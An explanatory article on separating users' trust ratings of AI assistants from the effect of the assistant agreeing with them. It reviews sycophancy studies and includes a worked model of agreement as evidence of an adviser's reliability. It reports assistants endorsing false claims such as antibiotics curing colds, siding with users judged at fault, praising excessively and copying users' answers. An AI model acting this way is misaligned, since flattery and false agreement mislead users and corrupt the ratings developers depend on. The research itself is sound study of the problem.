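# Measuring whether users find an AI assistant trustworthy, apart from whether it agrees with them

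## What a trust rating measures, and what counts as agreement

An AI assistant is a program, built on a large language model, that answers questions and carries out tasks in conversation. To learn whether people find it trustworthy, developers and outside researchers usually ask them. A user might mark a scale from 1 to 7 after a conversation, or read two answers and vote for the better one. Developers use these ratings and votes to compare models and train new ones.

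People tend to give higher ratings to an assistant that agrees with them. A high rating may mean that the assistant deserves reliance or that it took the user's side, and the rating alone can't show which. Naveed and Fain (2026) warn in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* that a response may earn a favourable rating because it agrees with the user, whether or not it is accurate or useful.

For example, a user with a cold might tell two AI assistants that they plan to take leftover antibiotics because antibiotics kill the virus that causes colds. This is false, because antibiotics act on bacteria and do nothing to a cold virus. One assistant politely corrects the user and adds that the tablets will not shorten the cold and may have side effects. The other says that the user is right and the plan is sensible. The user then rates how trustworthy each assistant is. Judged on the facts, the first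 assistant deserves the higher rating, but whether it gets one depends on how the user reacts to being contradicted and whether the correction persuaded them.

### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

An assistant's trustworthiness is how far it deserves to be relied on, whatever anyone thinks of it. Perceived trustworthiness is a user's judgment of how trustworthy it is. Trust is the user's willingness to depend on the assistant when a mistake would have consequences. Reliance is what the user then does with the output, here taking the tablets or not.

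This use of "trust" follows *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995), which is about colleagues and managers. It defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, in the expectation that they will do something that matters to the person trusting, whether or not that person can monitor or control the other party. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of how people work with machines such as autopilots and process controllers, instead defines trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent will help a person reach their goals in an uncertain situation where they could lose something. It defines reliance as the behaviour that may follow from that attitude.

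Wisniewski, Ting and Matzen (2024), in *Trust Us*, showed that the two definitions fit together. The attitude that Lee and See call trust is what Mayer and colleagues would call perceived trustworthiness. A person weighs it against the perceived risk of the situation, and the result is trust in Mayer's sense. A survey question such as "To what degree do you trust the AI?" measures an attitude, so it captures perceived trustworthiness, as do most trust ratings. Papers still use these terms inconsistently. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), for instance, uses "actual trust" for the trustworthiness of the system itself.

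The four can diverge in practice. Lee and See recount how the navigation system of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned and the crew let the ship drift off course for 24 hours until it ran aground. The system's perceived trustworthiness stayed high after its actual trustworthiness fell, which Lee and See call overtrust. They also describe distrust, as when paper-mill operators rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

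Naveed and Fain found something similar with assistants. They gave one model several sets of instructions and tested each version on a benchmark in which a simulated user keeps pressing for a wrong answer. The version told to put accuracy before agreement was right 81.9% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the model with no such instructions. Yet participants in their user studies rated the more accurate version as less trustworthy. The participants had discussed policy questions or drafted emails with it and had not seen how it performed on the benchmark, so the result is more a mismatch between two measurements than a misreading of evidence by the participants.

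A person can perceive a system as trustworthy without trusting it. In an example from Wisniewski and colleagues, a driver says that the navigation system is good at finding the best route in rush hour, but stays on the usual road. The driver may be sincere and still judge the familiar route the safer choice.

People can trust something without relying on it, and the reverse. Lee and See mention operators who trust the automation and intend to use it but don't have time to engage it. Mayer et al. give the example of an employee who cooperates with a coworker they don't trust, because a manager would punish the coworker for any betrayal. The user with the cold might leave the tablets alone because they trusted the assistant that corrected them, or because they noticed the expiry date.

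### What people judge when they judge trustworthiness

Mayer and colleagues reviewed earlier lists of what makes a party trustworthy, some with as many as ten items, and reduced them to three grounds for trust. Ability is the skills that give the party influence in a particular domain. Benevolence is the extent to which the party seems to want to do good to the person trusting it, apart from any benefit to itself. Integrity is adherence to principles that the person trusting it finds acceptable.

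The grounds for trust can vary separately. A mentor may know the profession well and be honest with everyone, but have no particular attachment to a junior employee, who would then hesitate to confess a mistake. A kind mentor who lacks ability can damage the employee's career while trying to help. Ability also depends on the task, so a single overall rating of an assistant combines its arithmetic, its medical knowledge and its advice on quarrels.

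Benevolence is hard to apply to software, since it is unclear that a program wants anything. Lee and See translate ability as performance, meaning what the automation does and how reliably. They translate integrity as process, meaning whether its algorithms suit the situation, and benevolence as purpose, meaning why the designers built the system and whether people are using it as intended.

Agreement can affect all of these judgments, though probably not equally. The user with the cold cannot easily check either assistant's ability, because they lack the knowledge to do so. Benevolence is easier to read into a reply, and support for the user's plan looks like goodwill. The definition of integrity includes a kind of agreement, because the user must accept the assistant's principles. A user may therefore be right to rate an assistant lower on integrity when its values clash with their own.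 Removing all agreement from a measure of perceived trustworthiness would also remove part of what people mean by trustworthiness.

Mayer and colleagues ask whether an employee should trust an able manager who repeatedly favours them but shows doubtful integrity towards other people. They leave the question open, since the employee has reason to feel safe but also reason to worry that the manager will eventually treat them like the others. An assistant that sides with whoever is typing raises the same doubt. One benchmark that Naveed and Fain used describes the same conflict from each party's point of view and counts how often a model clears both parties of wrongdoing.

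### Four things called agreement

Sycophancy is the usual name for an assistant's excessive agreement or flattery. In *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) reviewed 70 papers on the subject and found that the word covered quite different behaviours. These differences affect how models rank. Google's Gemini is the most sycophantic model tested on a benchmark of whether models give way when a user disputes a fact, but the least sycophantic on one that looks at how they respond to requests for personal advice. Of the 106 experts Ye and colleagues surveyed, 94.3% agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem in current systems, but the experts disagreed substantially about which behaviours qualify.

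The most studied behaviour is endorsing a factual claim, as when the assistant confirms that antibiotics kill cold viruses. The assistant can also endorse this false claim implicitly, by explaining how many tablets to take without mentioning that a virus causes the cold.

Approving of a user's conduct is different from agreeing with what they say. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) calls such approval social sycophancy, and points out that it can occur even when the model rejects what the user has said. For example, if a user writes that they think they did something wrong, and the model answers that they did not and that their actions make sense, it contradicts the user's stated belief but tells them what they hoped to hear. To measure how common such approval is, Cheng and colleagues tested 11 models on 2,000 Reddit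 posts for which forum members had voted that the writer was in the wrong. On average, the models said the writer was not at fault in 51% of cases.

Shifting stance means moving towards the user's opinion over the course of a conversation. The correcting assistant would shift if the user objected that antibiotics had always worked for them and it then conceded the point. A single reply cannot show a shift, because an assistant that agrees with the user may have held that view from the start. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) counts a response to new evidence as appropriate updating, so not every shift is a failure.

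Praise is a matter of tone, and strictly it is not agreement at all. An assistant can call the question brilliant and then correct the belief, or endorse the belief in one flat sentence. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Praise*, measure it on its own terms. They score how much praise a response contains, estimate how much the occasion warranted given the quality of the user's contribution and the ability one would expect of that user, and count only the surplus:

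excess praise = max(0, observed praise − warranted praise)

Warm congratulations for simple arithmetic are appropriate for a five-year-old but excessive for an engineer. The rate of excessive praise also varies by subject. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 praised excessively in 41.9% of responses on moral reasoning and 0.3% of those on chemistry, so an evaluation limited to factual questions would detect very little of it.

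### When agreement is warranted

Agreement is sometimes the right response. If the user had written that antibiotics are useless against a cold, the assistant should have agreed. If the user prefers honey and lemon to lozenges, they are entitled to that preference. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, build their measurements on this point. They label each user claim as valid, partially valid, invalid, unsupported, contested, a matter of faith or values, or unverifiable because it reports a personal experience. They then classify the response on a scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. A response counts as inappropriate agreement only if the claim called for a challenge and got none. A strong challenge to a valid claim is also an error, which they call inappropriate pushback, and an evaluation that simply penalised agreement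 would reward it.

Agreement is warranted when the user's claim is valid or the preference is theirs to have. Sycophancy is agreement or praise where correction, qualification or resistance was warranted.

Genuine agreement is easiest to distinguish from sycophancy when a question has a known answer. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) use only simple facts and sums that the model answers correctly when nobody has suggested an answer. They count agreement with a true claim as genuine and agreement with a false one as sycophantic. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* uses a broader definition, in which affirmation becomes sycophantic when it displaces independent judgment, even if nothing false has been said. Advice about quarrels and life choices requires the broader definition because there is no known answer, but the evaluator must then supply a standard.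 Cheng and colleagues used the votes of Reddit users and the advice of professional columnists, which they acknowledge probably reflect American norms.

Vennemeyer and colleagues also examined the patterns of activity inside the models that accompany each behaviour. Genuine and sycophantic agreement looked almost identical in the early layers but separated in deeper ones. By strengthening one pattern, the researchers could increase sycophantic agreement while leaving genuine agreement and praise largely unchanged. Users see only the assistant's reply, which repeats their claim in both cases, so a user who believes the claim has little reason to suspect a difference.

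### The rating as a sum

A rough way to set out the measurement problem is to treat a rating as a sum:

rating = merit + agreement effect + tone + rater's habits + noise

Merit is the part of a trust rating that reflects how trustworthy the assistant is. The agreement effect is how much the rating changes when the assistant agrees with the rater, with the correctness and style of the response held fixed. Tone covers praise, warmth and politeness. The rater's habits include any tendency to mark high or low, and what Mayer and colleagues call propensity to trust, a stable readiness to trust others that differs between people. Noise is accidental variation in the rating.

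Suppose the user with the cold gives the endorsing assistant a 6 and the correcting assistant a 5. The same person gave both marks, so their rating habits cancel out. If both assistants were equally polite and we ignore noise, the endorsing assistant's one-point lead is the difference in merit plus the difference in agreement. That lead could arise in different ways. The user may have partly recognized that the correction was sound, which lowered the endorsing assistant's relative score by two points, while agreement raised it by three. Or the user may have noticed no difference in merit, and agreement added one point.

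When the user is right, merit and agreement both raise the trust rating, so an assistant that agrees with everything looks as good as one that knows the answer. If the user's belief is false, merit and agreement at least affect the rating in opposite directions.

The agreement effect, as defined, includes lower ratings regardless of the user's motive. Some users mark the correcting assistant down because they dislike being contradicted, and others because they sincerely believe it got the medicine wrong, which makes a low rating fair from their point of view. The size of the effect also depends on what the agreeing assistant is compared with. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) compares an agreeing assistant with a neutral one that presents several perspectives, and in some of its studies adds an assistant that challenges the user. The gap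 between agreeing and neutral assistants may differ from the gap between agreeing and challenging ones.

Tone is hard to hold constant. Naveed and Fain's participants also found the more accurate version less respectful, so its lower trust rating may partly be a reaction to its tone. Tone can also change the effect of agreement. In *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, Sun and Wang (2026) had 224 people discuss self-driving cars with a chatbot that either adapted to their opinions or kept a balanced view, in either a complimentary or a neutral tone. Adapting raised trust when the tone was neutral but lowered it when the tone was complimentary, presumably because the combination looked insincere. A fuller version of the sum would need a term for this interaction.

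Collecting more ratings reduces only the noise. If ten thousand people who believe that antibiotics cure colds rated the two assistants, their average ratings would be very precise but would still include the full agreement effect.

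## How far agreement raises ratings of trust and quality

*The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness* (Carl Hovland and Walter Weiss, 1951) tested whether a source's credibility affects how much it persuades people. College students read articles on four topical questions, such as whether shops should keep selling antihistamines without a prescription. The text of each article stayed the same, but the named source varied. The antihistamine article was attributed to either a medical journal or a mass-circulation picture magazine, and an article on atomic submarines to either the physicist Robert Oppenheimer or the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*. The net share of students who moved towards the article's position was 23.0% with the credible sources and 6.6% with the others.

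Hovland, Irving Janis and Harold Kelley later split credibility into expertness and trustworthiness in *Communication and Persuasion* (1953). Expertness is the degree to which the audience thinks a source knows the truth, and trustworthiness is the degree to which it thinks the source intends to tell it. These are close to ability and integrity on Mayer and colleagues' list, except that both describe what the audience perceives.

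Hovland and Weiss varied the source of a fixed message, but measuring the effect of agreement requires a fixed source whose position varies. Dan Kahan, Hank Jenkins-Smith and Donald Braman (2011) did this in *Cultural Cognition of Scientific Consensus*, an experiment with about 1,500 American adults. They invented a climate scientist with a doctorate from one leading university, a chair at another and membership of the National Academy of Sciences. Each participant saw his photograph, his credentials and one of two excerpts, assigned at random, from a book he had supposedly written. In one excerpt he warned that human activity was causing dangerous warming, and in the other he argued that the evidence was too weak to say so. Participants then stated whether they agreed that he was a trustworthy and knowledgeable expert.

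Kahan and colleagues had also measured the participants' values. Egalitarian communitarians, as they call people who favour equality and collective solutions, tend to worry about climate change. Hierarchical individualists, who favour established authority and free markets, tend to doubt that it is dangerous. When the scientist gave his warning, 88% of the egalitarian communitarians accepted him as a trustworthy expert, but only 23% of the hierarchical individualists did. When the same man with the same credentials doubted the evidence, the hierarchical individualists were more likely to accept him. Participants divided in the same way over experts on nuclear waste and on concealed handguns.

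These percentages count people who agreed with a statement, so they do not translate into points on a trust scale. The statement also covered both knowledge and trustworthiness, so the answers cannot show whether sceptical participants thought the scientist ignorant or dishonest. Charm cannot explain why participants' opinions of the scientist depended on which side he took, because he never addressed the reader or praised anyone. An AI assistant, by contrast, replies after the user has stated a view, and can fit both its position and its tone to that view.

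### Advice about quarrels

Cheng and colleagues ran three preregistered experiments, with 2,405 participants, on how people judge an assistant that takes their side. In two of them, participants imagined being the person in one of four disputes from Reddit. Forum members had voted that this person was in the wrong, but GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, had taken the person's side. Each participant read one reply, which either approved of the person's conduct or condemned it. In the other experiment, participants recalled a conflict of their own and discussed it with a version of GPT-4o for eight rounds. The researchers had instructed the model to treat the participant's actions either as reasonable and justified or as unreasonable and unjustified.

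Afterwards, participants rated the quality of the response and how likely they were to return with similar questions, both from 1 to 7. They also completed a trust scale from 0 to 7, with separate scores for performance trust (the belief that the assistant is capable) and moral trust (the belief that it has integrity). The table shows how many points higher each score was after an approving response than after a disapproving one.

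| Experiment | Participants | Quality | Performance trust | Moral trust | Likelihood of return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, with warm or plain replies | 804 | +0.64 | +0.47 | +0.61 | +0.83 |
| Imagined dispute, with a human or an AI as the stated author | 801 | +0.90 | +0.68 | +0.68 | +0.96 |
| Live chat about a real dispute | 800 | +0.46 | +0.43 | +0.45 | +0.61 |

Every gain in the table is statistically significant, and most of the gains on the trust scale are about half a point. For comparison, the researchers in the authorship experiment told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had, although an AI had written all of them. The human label raised moral trust (the adviser's perceived integrity) by 1.09 points and performance trust (its perceived capability) by 0.56. Approval therefore raised moral trust less than the human label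 did, and performance trust slightly more.

How much of the gain comes from agreement itself depends on who was right. In the imagined disputes, participants played a person whom the forum had already judged to be in the wrong. By that standard the condemning reply showed better judgment, and any credit participants gave it for this would have reduced the approving reply's lead. In the live chats, there was no such verdict, and the disapproving model condemned participants' conduct whatever it had been. Some of them must have done nothing wrong, and they had good reason to trust that model less. Part of the gain in the live chats therefore probably comes from the approving model being right about those participants.

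In the live chats, approval also raised participants' belief that they had been in the right by 1.03 points out of seven, more than twice its effect on either kind of trust. Someone the assistant has convinced will naturally think its judgment was good. So the trust scores combine any pleasure in being supported with a sincere opinion that the assistant got the case right, and the experiments cannot separate the two.

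Half of the replies in the experiment on style were warm and informal, like messages from a close friend, and half were plain. Warmth had no detectable effect on how right participants felt, but approval raised moral trust by 0.57 points less in warm replies than in plain ones. If the 0.61 in the table is the gain for plain replies, as is usual in such an analysis, then approval raised moral trust by almost nothing in warm replies. The confidence interval for the 0.57-point difference only just excludes zero, so the finding needs repeating.

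The evidence on whether participants noticed that the assistant was taking their side is less clear than press coverage suggests. According to *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice*, Stanford's news article about the study, participants reported that both assistants were objective at the same rate. That comparison comes from open-ended comments, not from a rating. Cheng and colleagues used GPT-4o to identify comments that described the AI as objective or unbiased, which made up 7% of comments on the agreeing assistant and 8% of those on the disagreeing one. More than nine in ten participants did not raise the matter, and the researchers call the analysis limited and exploratory. A direct question is easy to add. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), participants rated from 1 to 7 how objective the chatbot's responses seemed.

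Cheng and colleagues collected an objectivity rating in the experiment on authorship and used it to see whom the replies influenced most. Approving replies had a stronger effect on participants who thought the adviser was objective, making them more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to make amends.

### Bias in political conversations

The best evidence on perceived bias comes from politics. Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments with 3,285 participants for *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, and Hedrih (2026) describes the experiments in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*. In the first, 1,083 Americans talked to GPT-4o. One group discussed gun control with a version instructed to validate their views, another with a version instructed to question their views, and a third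 with the default model. A control group talked about owning cats and dogs. The second experiment used a newer model, GPT-5, and covered abortion, immigration and universal healthcare.

Participants saw the agreeing chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeing ones as highly biased, although the first had been instructed to lean towards the participant's view and the second away from it. Participants mostly noticed the bias that went against them. Kahan and colleagues found something similar with their invented scientist, but here the participants had talked with the source and seen how it argued. Bias is not the same as untrustworthiness, but a person who thinks an adviser is highly biased is unlikely to rate its integrity highly.

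The last experiment further divided the agreeing and disagreeing chatbots into versions that supplied facts and versions that only validated or disagreed. Validation accounted for how much people enjoyed the conversation, while one-sided facts accounted for the change in their political attitudes. According to Iyer (2025), in *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'*, the agreeing and disagreeing chatbots did not differ in how extreme they left people's views when they supplied no facts. A user can therefore enjoy being validated without being persuaded of anything, and a satisfaction score would reflect that enjoyment even if the assistant had offered no information.

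### Where agreement failed to raise trust

Sun and Wang had chatbots discuss self-driving cars in either a complimentary or a neutral tone, and traced the effect on trust to how authentic the chatbot seemed. They asked participants whether its responses felt artificial or insincere, and whether it was pretending in order to please. Scores are out of 7, and higher scores mean the chatbot seemed more authentic.

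| Tone | Adapted to the user's opinion | Kept a balanced view |
|---|---|---|
| Complimentary | 3.55 | 4.03 |
| Neutral | 4.09 | 3.71 |

Averaged over the two tones, adapting made no difference to authenticity ratings. It raised them by 0.38 points when the chatbot was neutral and lowered them by 0.48 when it was full of praise. Participants' comments may explain the difference. Of the people whose chatbot both praised and agreed with them, 26 expressed suspicion, and one compared it to a "yes man". A man whose chatbot agreed in a neutral tone thought it did so because he "was making good points", not because it was programmed to.

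People whose chatbot adapted also felt less irritated and looked for fewer flaws in its answers, and Sun and Wang estimate that this raised their trust in its competence by about a quarter of a point. Agreement that looks insincere can therefore still gain some trust by sparing the user an argument, and the overall effect depends on whether that gain is larger than the loss from seeming insincere.

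These results come from short conversations on a single topic, and the two tones differed less than intended. When participants rated how complimentary each chatbot was, the complimentary one scored 4.97 and the neutral one 4.81, so most of them can hardly have noticed the difference. The interaction between tone and agreement is only narrowly statistically significant (p = .033), but it is more credible because it is in the same direction as the result on warm replies in Cheng and colleagues' experiment.

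In one of Naveed and Fain's studies, instructing a model to be more agreeable than its default did not significantly raise users' ratings of trust, respect or satisfaction. The study had 200 people discuss three policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should become standard, with one of four versions of the model. Two versions had instructions to be more agreeable than the default, one moderately and the other even at the expense of accuracy. Participants gave the default version an average of 4.26 out of 5 for trust and the accuracy-first version 3.73. After statistical adjustment, the gap between these two was 0.52 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.25 to 0.78.

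The default version was already agreeable. Naveed and Fain tested all four versions on questions where the user states a view and the model picks one of two answers. A model that ignored the user's view would match it about half the time. On one set of these questions, the accuracy-first version agreed with the user 54.8% of the time, the default 71.7% and the most agreeable version 89.5%. Trust was half a point higher with the default than with the accuracy-first version, but was not detectably higher when the model was more agreeable than the default.

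Users may notice when an assistant opposes them but hardly care whether it supports them often or nearly always. The scale may also be part of the explanation, because an average of 4.26 out of 5 leaves little room for a higher score. Or the participants may not have been reacting to agreement at all. Naveed and Fain report lower trust in the accuracy-first version only in comparison with the default, although it scored below all three other versions on respect and satisfaction. If agreement were the main cause, the most agreeable version should also have a clear lead in trust over the accuracy-first one.

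Some users do not notice the difference between more and less sycophantic assistants. In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) gave novices a technical problem to solve with chatbots that were either high or low in sycophancy. Participants rated the two as equally helpful and reliable, although they gave the less sycophantic chatbot higher marks for offering alternative ideas and felt that they had improved more at the task with it. One participant still believed the problem was something else after a chatbot identified it as overfitting, a common fault in machine-learning models, so they treated the correction as an error and gave the chatbot a low mark for reliability.

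### Disapproving, neutral and default assistants

*Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (Song and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the measured effect of agreement can depend on what it is compared with. The study's 83 participants prepared for an online discussion by talking to a chatbot that reinforced their opinion, opposed it or stayed balanced. Average trust was 5.17 for the reinforcing chatbot, 4.56 for the opposing one and 5.49 for the balanced one. The reinforcing chatbot therefore scored 0.61 points higher than the opposing one, a gain similar to those in Cheng and colleagues' experiments, but 0.32 points lower than the balanced one. Only the two gaps with the opposing chatbot were statistically significant, so the study does not establish that people trust a balanced chatbot more than an agreeing one. It does suggest that much of the apparent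 gain from agreement comes from people trusting a chatbot less when it opposes them.

The experiments on quarrels cannot settle this, because they compare approval only with disapproval. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral baseline, explaining that people often took "neutral" replies as implicit approval. A user who describes what they did and asks what to do next may well take any answer that does not object as approval.

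Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues worked harder to build a neutral assistant in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. Models tend to agree with users even when not told to, so they had GPT-4o write a reply and then removed any remaining validation in a second pass. For the challenging assistant, they added a hidden exchange in which a user asks the model to point out flaws in their reasoning. All three assistants had the same instructions on tone and format.

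In one study by Ibrahim and colleagues, 391 people discussed a personal situation with either the agreeing or the neutral assistant, then rated the support they received. They report the differences as Cohen's d, the gap between two averages divided by the spread of individual scores, where 0.2 is conventionally small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. The agreeing assistant scored 0.54 higher on emotional support, 0.73 higher on esteem (a sense that it recognised the user's strengths) and 0.39 higher on certainty about what to do. The difference on informational support (practical advice and new perspectives) was 0.07, which was not significant.

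A longer, three-week study compared all three assistants, with 1,364 participants including a control group that used no AI. People with the agreeing assistant found their conversations more helpful, and felt more understood, than people with either of the others. They also felt more certain of their views than people with the challenging assistant, but no more certain than people with the neutral one. The difference in certainty is therefore probably because being challenged makes people less certain. Without the neutral assistant for comparison, the researchers might have attributed it to agreement instead.

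Finally, 500 people tried all three assistants, unlabeled and in random order, and chose the one they most wanted to keep talking to. The agreeing assistant was the choice of 54.6%, compared with the third expected by chance. Those people were more likely than the others to say that their choice understood them best, but no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice. People who preferred the challenging assistant were more likely to say that it gave the most objective advice.

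This seems at odds with Rathje and colleagues' finding that people see disagreeing chatbots as highly biased. The two results come from different groups, since only the minority who liked the challenging assistant gave reasons for choosing it. The topics also differed, and an objection to someone's plans for a friendship may seem less partisan than an objection to their views on guns. People who had just heard three responses to the same problem may also have noticed that one approved of everything, while someone who has talked only to an agreeing assistant has nothing to compare it with. Neither study tested these explanations. The published results of Ibrahim and colleagues also cover support, helpfulness and preference rather than trust, so they are only indirect evidence about trust ratings.

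A neutral assistant is a sensible comparison for opinions and personal decisions, where several views are reasonable. It makes less sense for plain facts. Telling the user with the cold that some people find antibiotics helpful and others do not would sound balanced but mislead them. When a user makes a false factual claim, the honest alternative to agreeing is to correct them, so the relevant gap in ratings is the larger one, between an agreeing assistant and an opposing one.

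Many studies are also hard to interpret because they use an unmodified model as the comparison, and default models differ in how much they agree. If people trust an agreeable assistant no more than the default, the default may already have been agreeable. The default version in Naveed and Fain's study matched users' stated views between 71.7% and 79.9% of the time, depending on the questions. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), 557 people tried to discover a hidden rule about number sequences with the help of an AI. The unmodified model hindered discovery and inflated confidence about as much as one explicitly told to be sycophantic. But when Rathje and colleagues had people discuss gun control with an unmodified GPT-4o, it did not make their views significantly more extreme, as Iyer notes, while the validating version did.

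### What changed along with agreement

Kahan and colleagues could keep the scientist's photograph and credentials the same and change only the excerpt. None of the experiments on assistants isolated agreement completely, because when a model argues the other side, its facts and often its manner change too.

| Experiment | Comparison for the agreeing source | Tone | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kahan and colleagues | The same expert with the opposite position | No direct contact with the reader | Arguments changed with the position |
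| Cheng and colleagues, imagined disputes | A disapproving reply | Same style on both sides, with warmth as a separate factor in one experiment | Verdict and arguments changed |
| Cheng and colleagues, live chats | A disapproving assistant | No separate control | Verdict and arguments changed |
| Rathje and colleagues | A questioning chatbot, and in two experiments also the default | Validation changed with agreement | Facts present or absent as a separate factor in the last experiment |
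| Sun and Wang | A balanced chatbot | Praise as a separate factor | Choice of facts changed with the stance |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | A neutral assistant, and in two studies also a challenging one | Same instructions for all | Perspectives and advice changed |
| Naveed and Fain | The default and an accuracy-first version | Changed with agreement | Changed with agreement |

The imagined disputes come closest to isolating the effect of agreement. Cheng and colleagues had GPT-4o create the disapproving replies by rewriting its own approving ones to reach the opposite verdict. The rewrites followed the Reddit commenters' arguments but kept the model's original style, so participants who preferred the approving replies were not reacting to a blunter tone in the disapproving ones. They may still have found the approving replies' arguments better, since the two versions gave different reasons.

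The live chats were less controlled. The approving assistant asked participants to consider the other person's point of view in fewer than 10% of its messages, much less often than the disapproving one did. Some participants may have rated the disapproving assistant lower because it kept bringing up the person they had quarrelled with, though doing so is part of giving good advice about a quarrel.

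Sun and Wang separated praise from agreement, and gave every version of their chatbot the same background material on self-driving cars. But they told the adapting chatbot to use that material selectively. For users in favour of the cars, it emphasised the benefits and played down the concerns, and for sceptical users it did the reverse. The balanced chatbot gave both sides, so its users received more complete information as well as less agreement. If they valued completeness, the experiment understates how much agreement alone would raise ratings.

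Naveed and Fain changed more of the assistant's behavior at once than the other studies did. They instructed their accuracy-first version to point out problems in the user's reasoning, to hold its position unless the user gave a good reason to change it, and to remain respectful. Participants still rated it 3.66 out of 5 for respect, compared with 4.47 for the most agreeable version. Naveed and Fain state that their study cannot separate the effect of disagreement from that of tone.

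## When agreement is evidence that an adviser is reliable

People who trust an adviser more for agreeing with them may be reasoning well. They often cannot check the advice they get, and their own opinion may be all they have to compare it with. Pescetelli and Yeung (2020) argue in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation* that this comparison is a sensible way to judge an adviser's competence, as long as the adviser's errors are independent of one's own.

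The argument is simplest for questions with two possible answers. It assumes that the user is right more often than chance and that the adviser judges independently, so that its chance of being right is the same whether the user is right or wrong. If both are usually right, they will often agree on the right answer, and a more accurate adviser will do so more often. So if one adviser agrees with the user more often than another does, it is probably more accurate.

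### How often an independent adviser agrees

Suppose the user answers a share *a* of the questions correctly and the adviser a share *b*. They agree when both are right, which happens on a share *ab* of the questions. They also agree when both are wrong, because there is only one wrong answer to choose. Adding the two cases gives:

agreement rate = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)

If a user is right 70% of the time and an adviser 80%, then over 100 questions they will both be right on 56 and both wrong on 6, so they will agree on 62. With an adviser who is right 60% of the time, the counts are 42 and 12, so they will agree on 54. The better adviser agrees with the user more often, but a 20-point gap in accuracy produces a gap of only 8 points in agreement, and the size of that reduction depends on how often the user is right.

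| User's accuracy | Agreement with an 80% accurate adviser | Agreement with a 60% accurate adviser | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 80% | 60% | 20 points |
| 90% | 74% | 58% | 16 points |
| 70% | 62% | 54% | 8 points |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | none |
| 30% | 38% | 46% | 8 points the other way |

A user who knows their own accuracy can rearrange the formula to work out the adviser's:

b = (agreement rate + a − 1) / (2a − 1)

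With an agreement rate of 0.62 and a user accuracy of 0.7, the adviser's accuracy is 0.32 divided by 0.4, or 0.8. If the user's accuracy is 0.5, the formula divides by zero. A user who is guessing will agree with every independent adviser half the time, so agreement is no evidence that an adviser is reliable. If the user's accuracy is below 0.5, the adviser who disagrees more is the more accurate one. People can easily fall below chance on subjects where a misconception is common, such as what antibiotics do, and they usually won't know it.

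Pescetelli and Yeung point out that using the agreement rate as the adviser's accuracy, without the correction, underestimates the adviser unless the user is always right. The user in the example would estimate the better adviser's accuracy at 62% instead of 80%. Users who overestimate their own accuracy also underestimate the adviser, even with the correction. If the same user believed they were right 90% of the time, the formula would give 65%.

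Judging reliability by agreement also takes many questions. To tell the two advisers apart by the usual standard of statistical significance, the user would have to ask each about 290 questions, compared with about 40 if they had an answer key. Someone who has asked an assistant a dozen questions has very little evidence of this kind, however strong their impression.

Agreement is more informative on questions with more than two possible answers, because two people who are both wrong will often choose different wrong answers. With four options, and errors spread evenly over the three wrong ones, the two advisers would agree with the user who is right 70% of the time on 58% and 46% of questions, a gap of 12 points instead of 8. But errors are seldom spread evenly. If most people who get a question wrong give the same popular answer, the extra options help very little.

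### When the adviser's answer depends on the user's

The argument fails if the adviser's answer depends on the user's. Suppose the adviser who is 80% accurate starts copying the user on a random half of the questions and still judges the rest independently. On the copied half, the adviser always agrees with the user and, like the user, is right 70% of the time. Agreement rises from 62% to 81%, while accuracy falls from 80% to 75%.

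| Share of answers copied | Agreement | Accuracy | User's errors corrected, per 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 80% | 24 |
| A quarter | 71.5% | 77.5% | 18 |
| Half | 81% | 75% | 12 |
| All | 100% | 70% | 0 |

The fall in accuracy looks modest because copying makes the adviser slightly more accurate on the questions the user gets right. This partly offsets the loss on the 30 questions the user gets wrong, where the adviser used to correct 24 errors and now corrects 12. An adviser that knows less than the user could even improve its accuracy by copying, though the user would learn nothing from getting their own answers back.

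In principle, the user could notice that the adviser isn't independent. An independent adviser that never made a mistake would agree with a 70% accurate user 70% of the time, so an agreement rate of 81% is impossible without some dependence between them. For 81% agreement, the formula gives an accuracy of 127.5%. But a user who wrongly believes that they are right 90% of the time would get a plausible 89% and conclude that they had found an excellent adviser. Overconfidence therefore makes a copying adviser look better, and it also makes an independent adviser look less accurate than it is.

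In the simplest case, an adviser shares the user's errors by copying their opinions. An adviser who reads the same newspapers as the user, or is misled by the same evidence, will also share their errors. A sycophantic assistant does something closer to copying, because it has the user's opinion when it answers.

### Experiments with simulated advisers

In three experiments, Pescetelli and Yeung tested how people judge advisers. Participants saw two boxes of dots for 160 milliseconds and decided which box held more. The program adjusted the difficulty so that everyone was right about 70% of the time. After each decision, participants stated how confident they were, heard the opinion of a simulated adviser with a face and a recorded voice, and gave a final answer. Half of the participants then heard a tone if that answer was wrong, and the other half got no feedback on individual answers.

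The researchers measured trust in two ways. Every two rounds, participants rated each adviser on qualities such as accuracy and trustworthiness, and the researchers combined the ratings into a score for perceived competence. They also recorded how far each piece of advice moved the participant's confidence, which they call influence.

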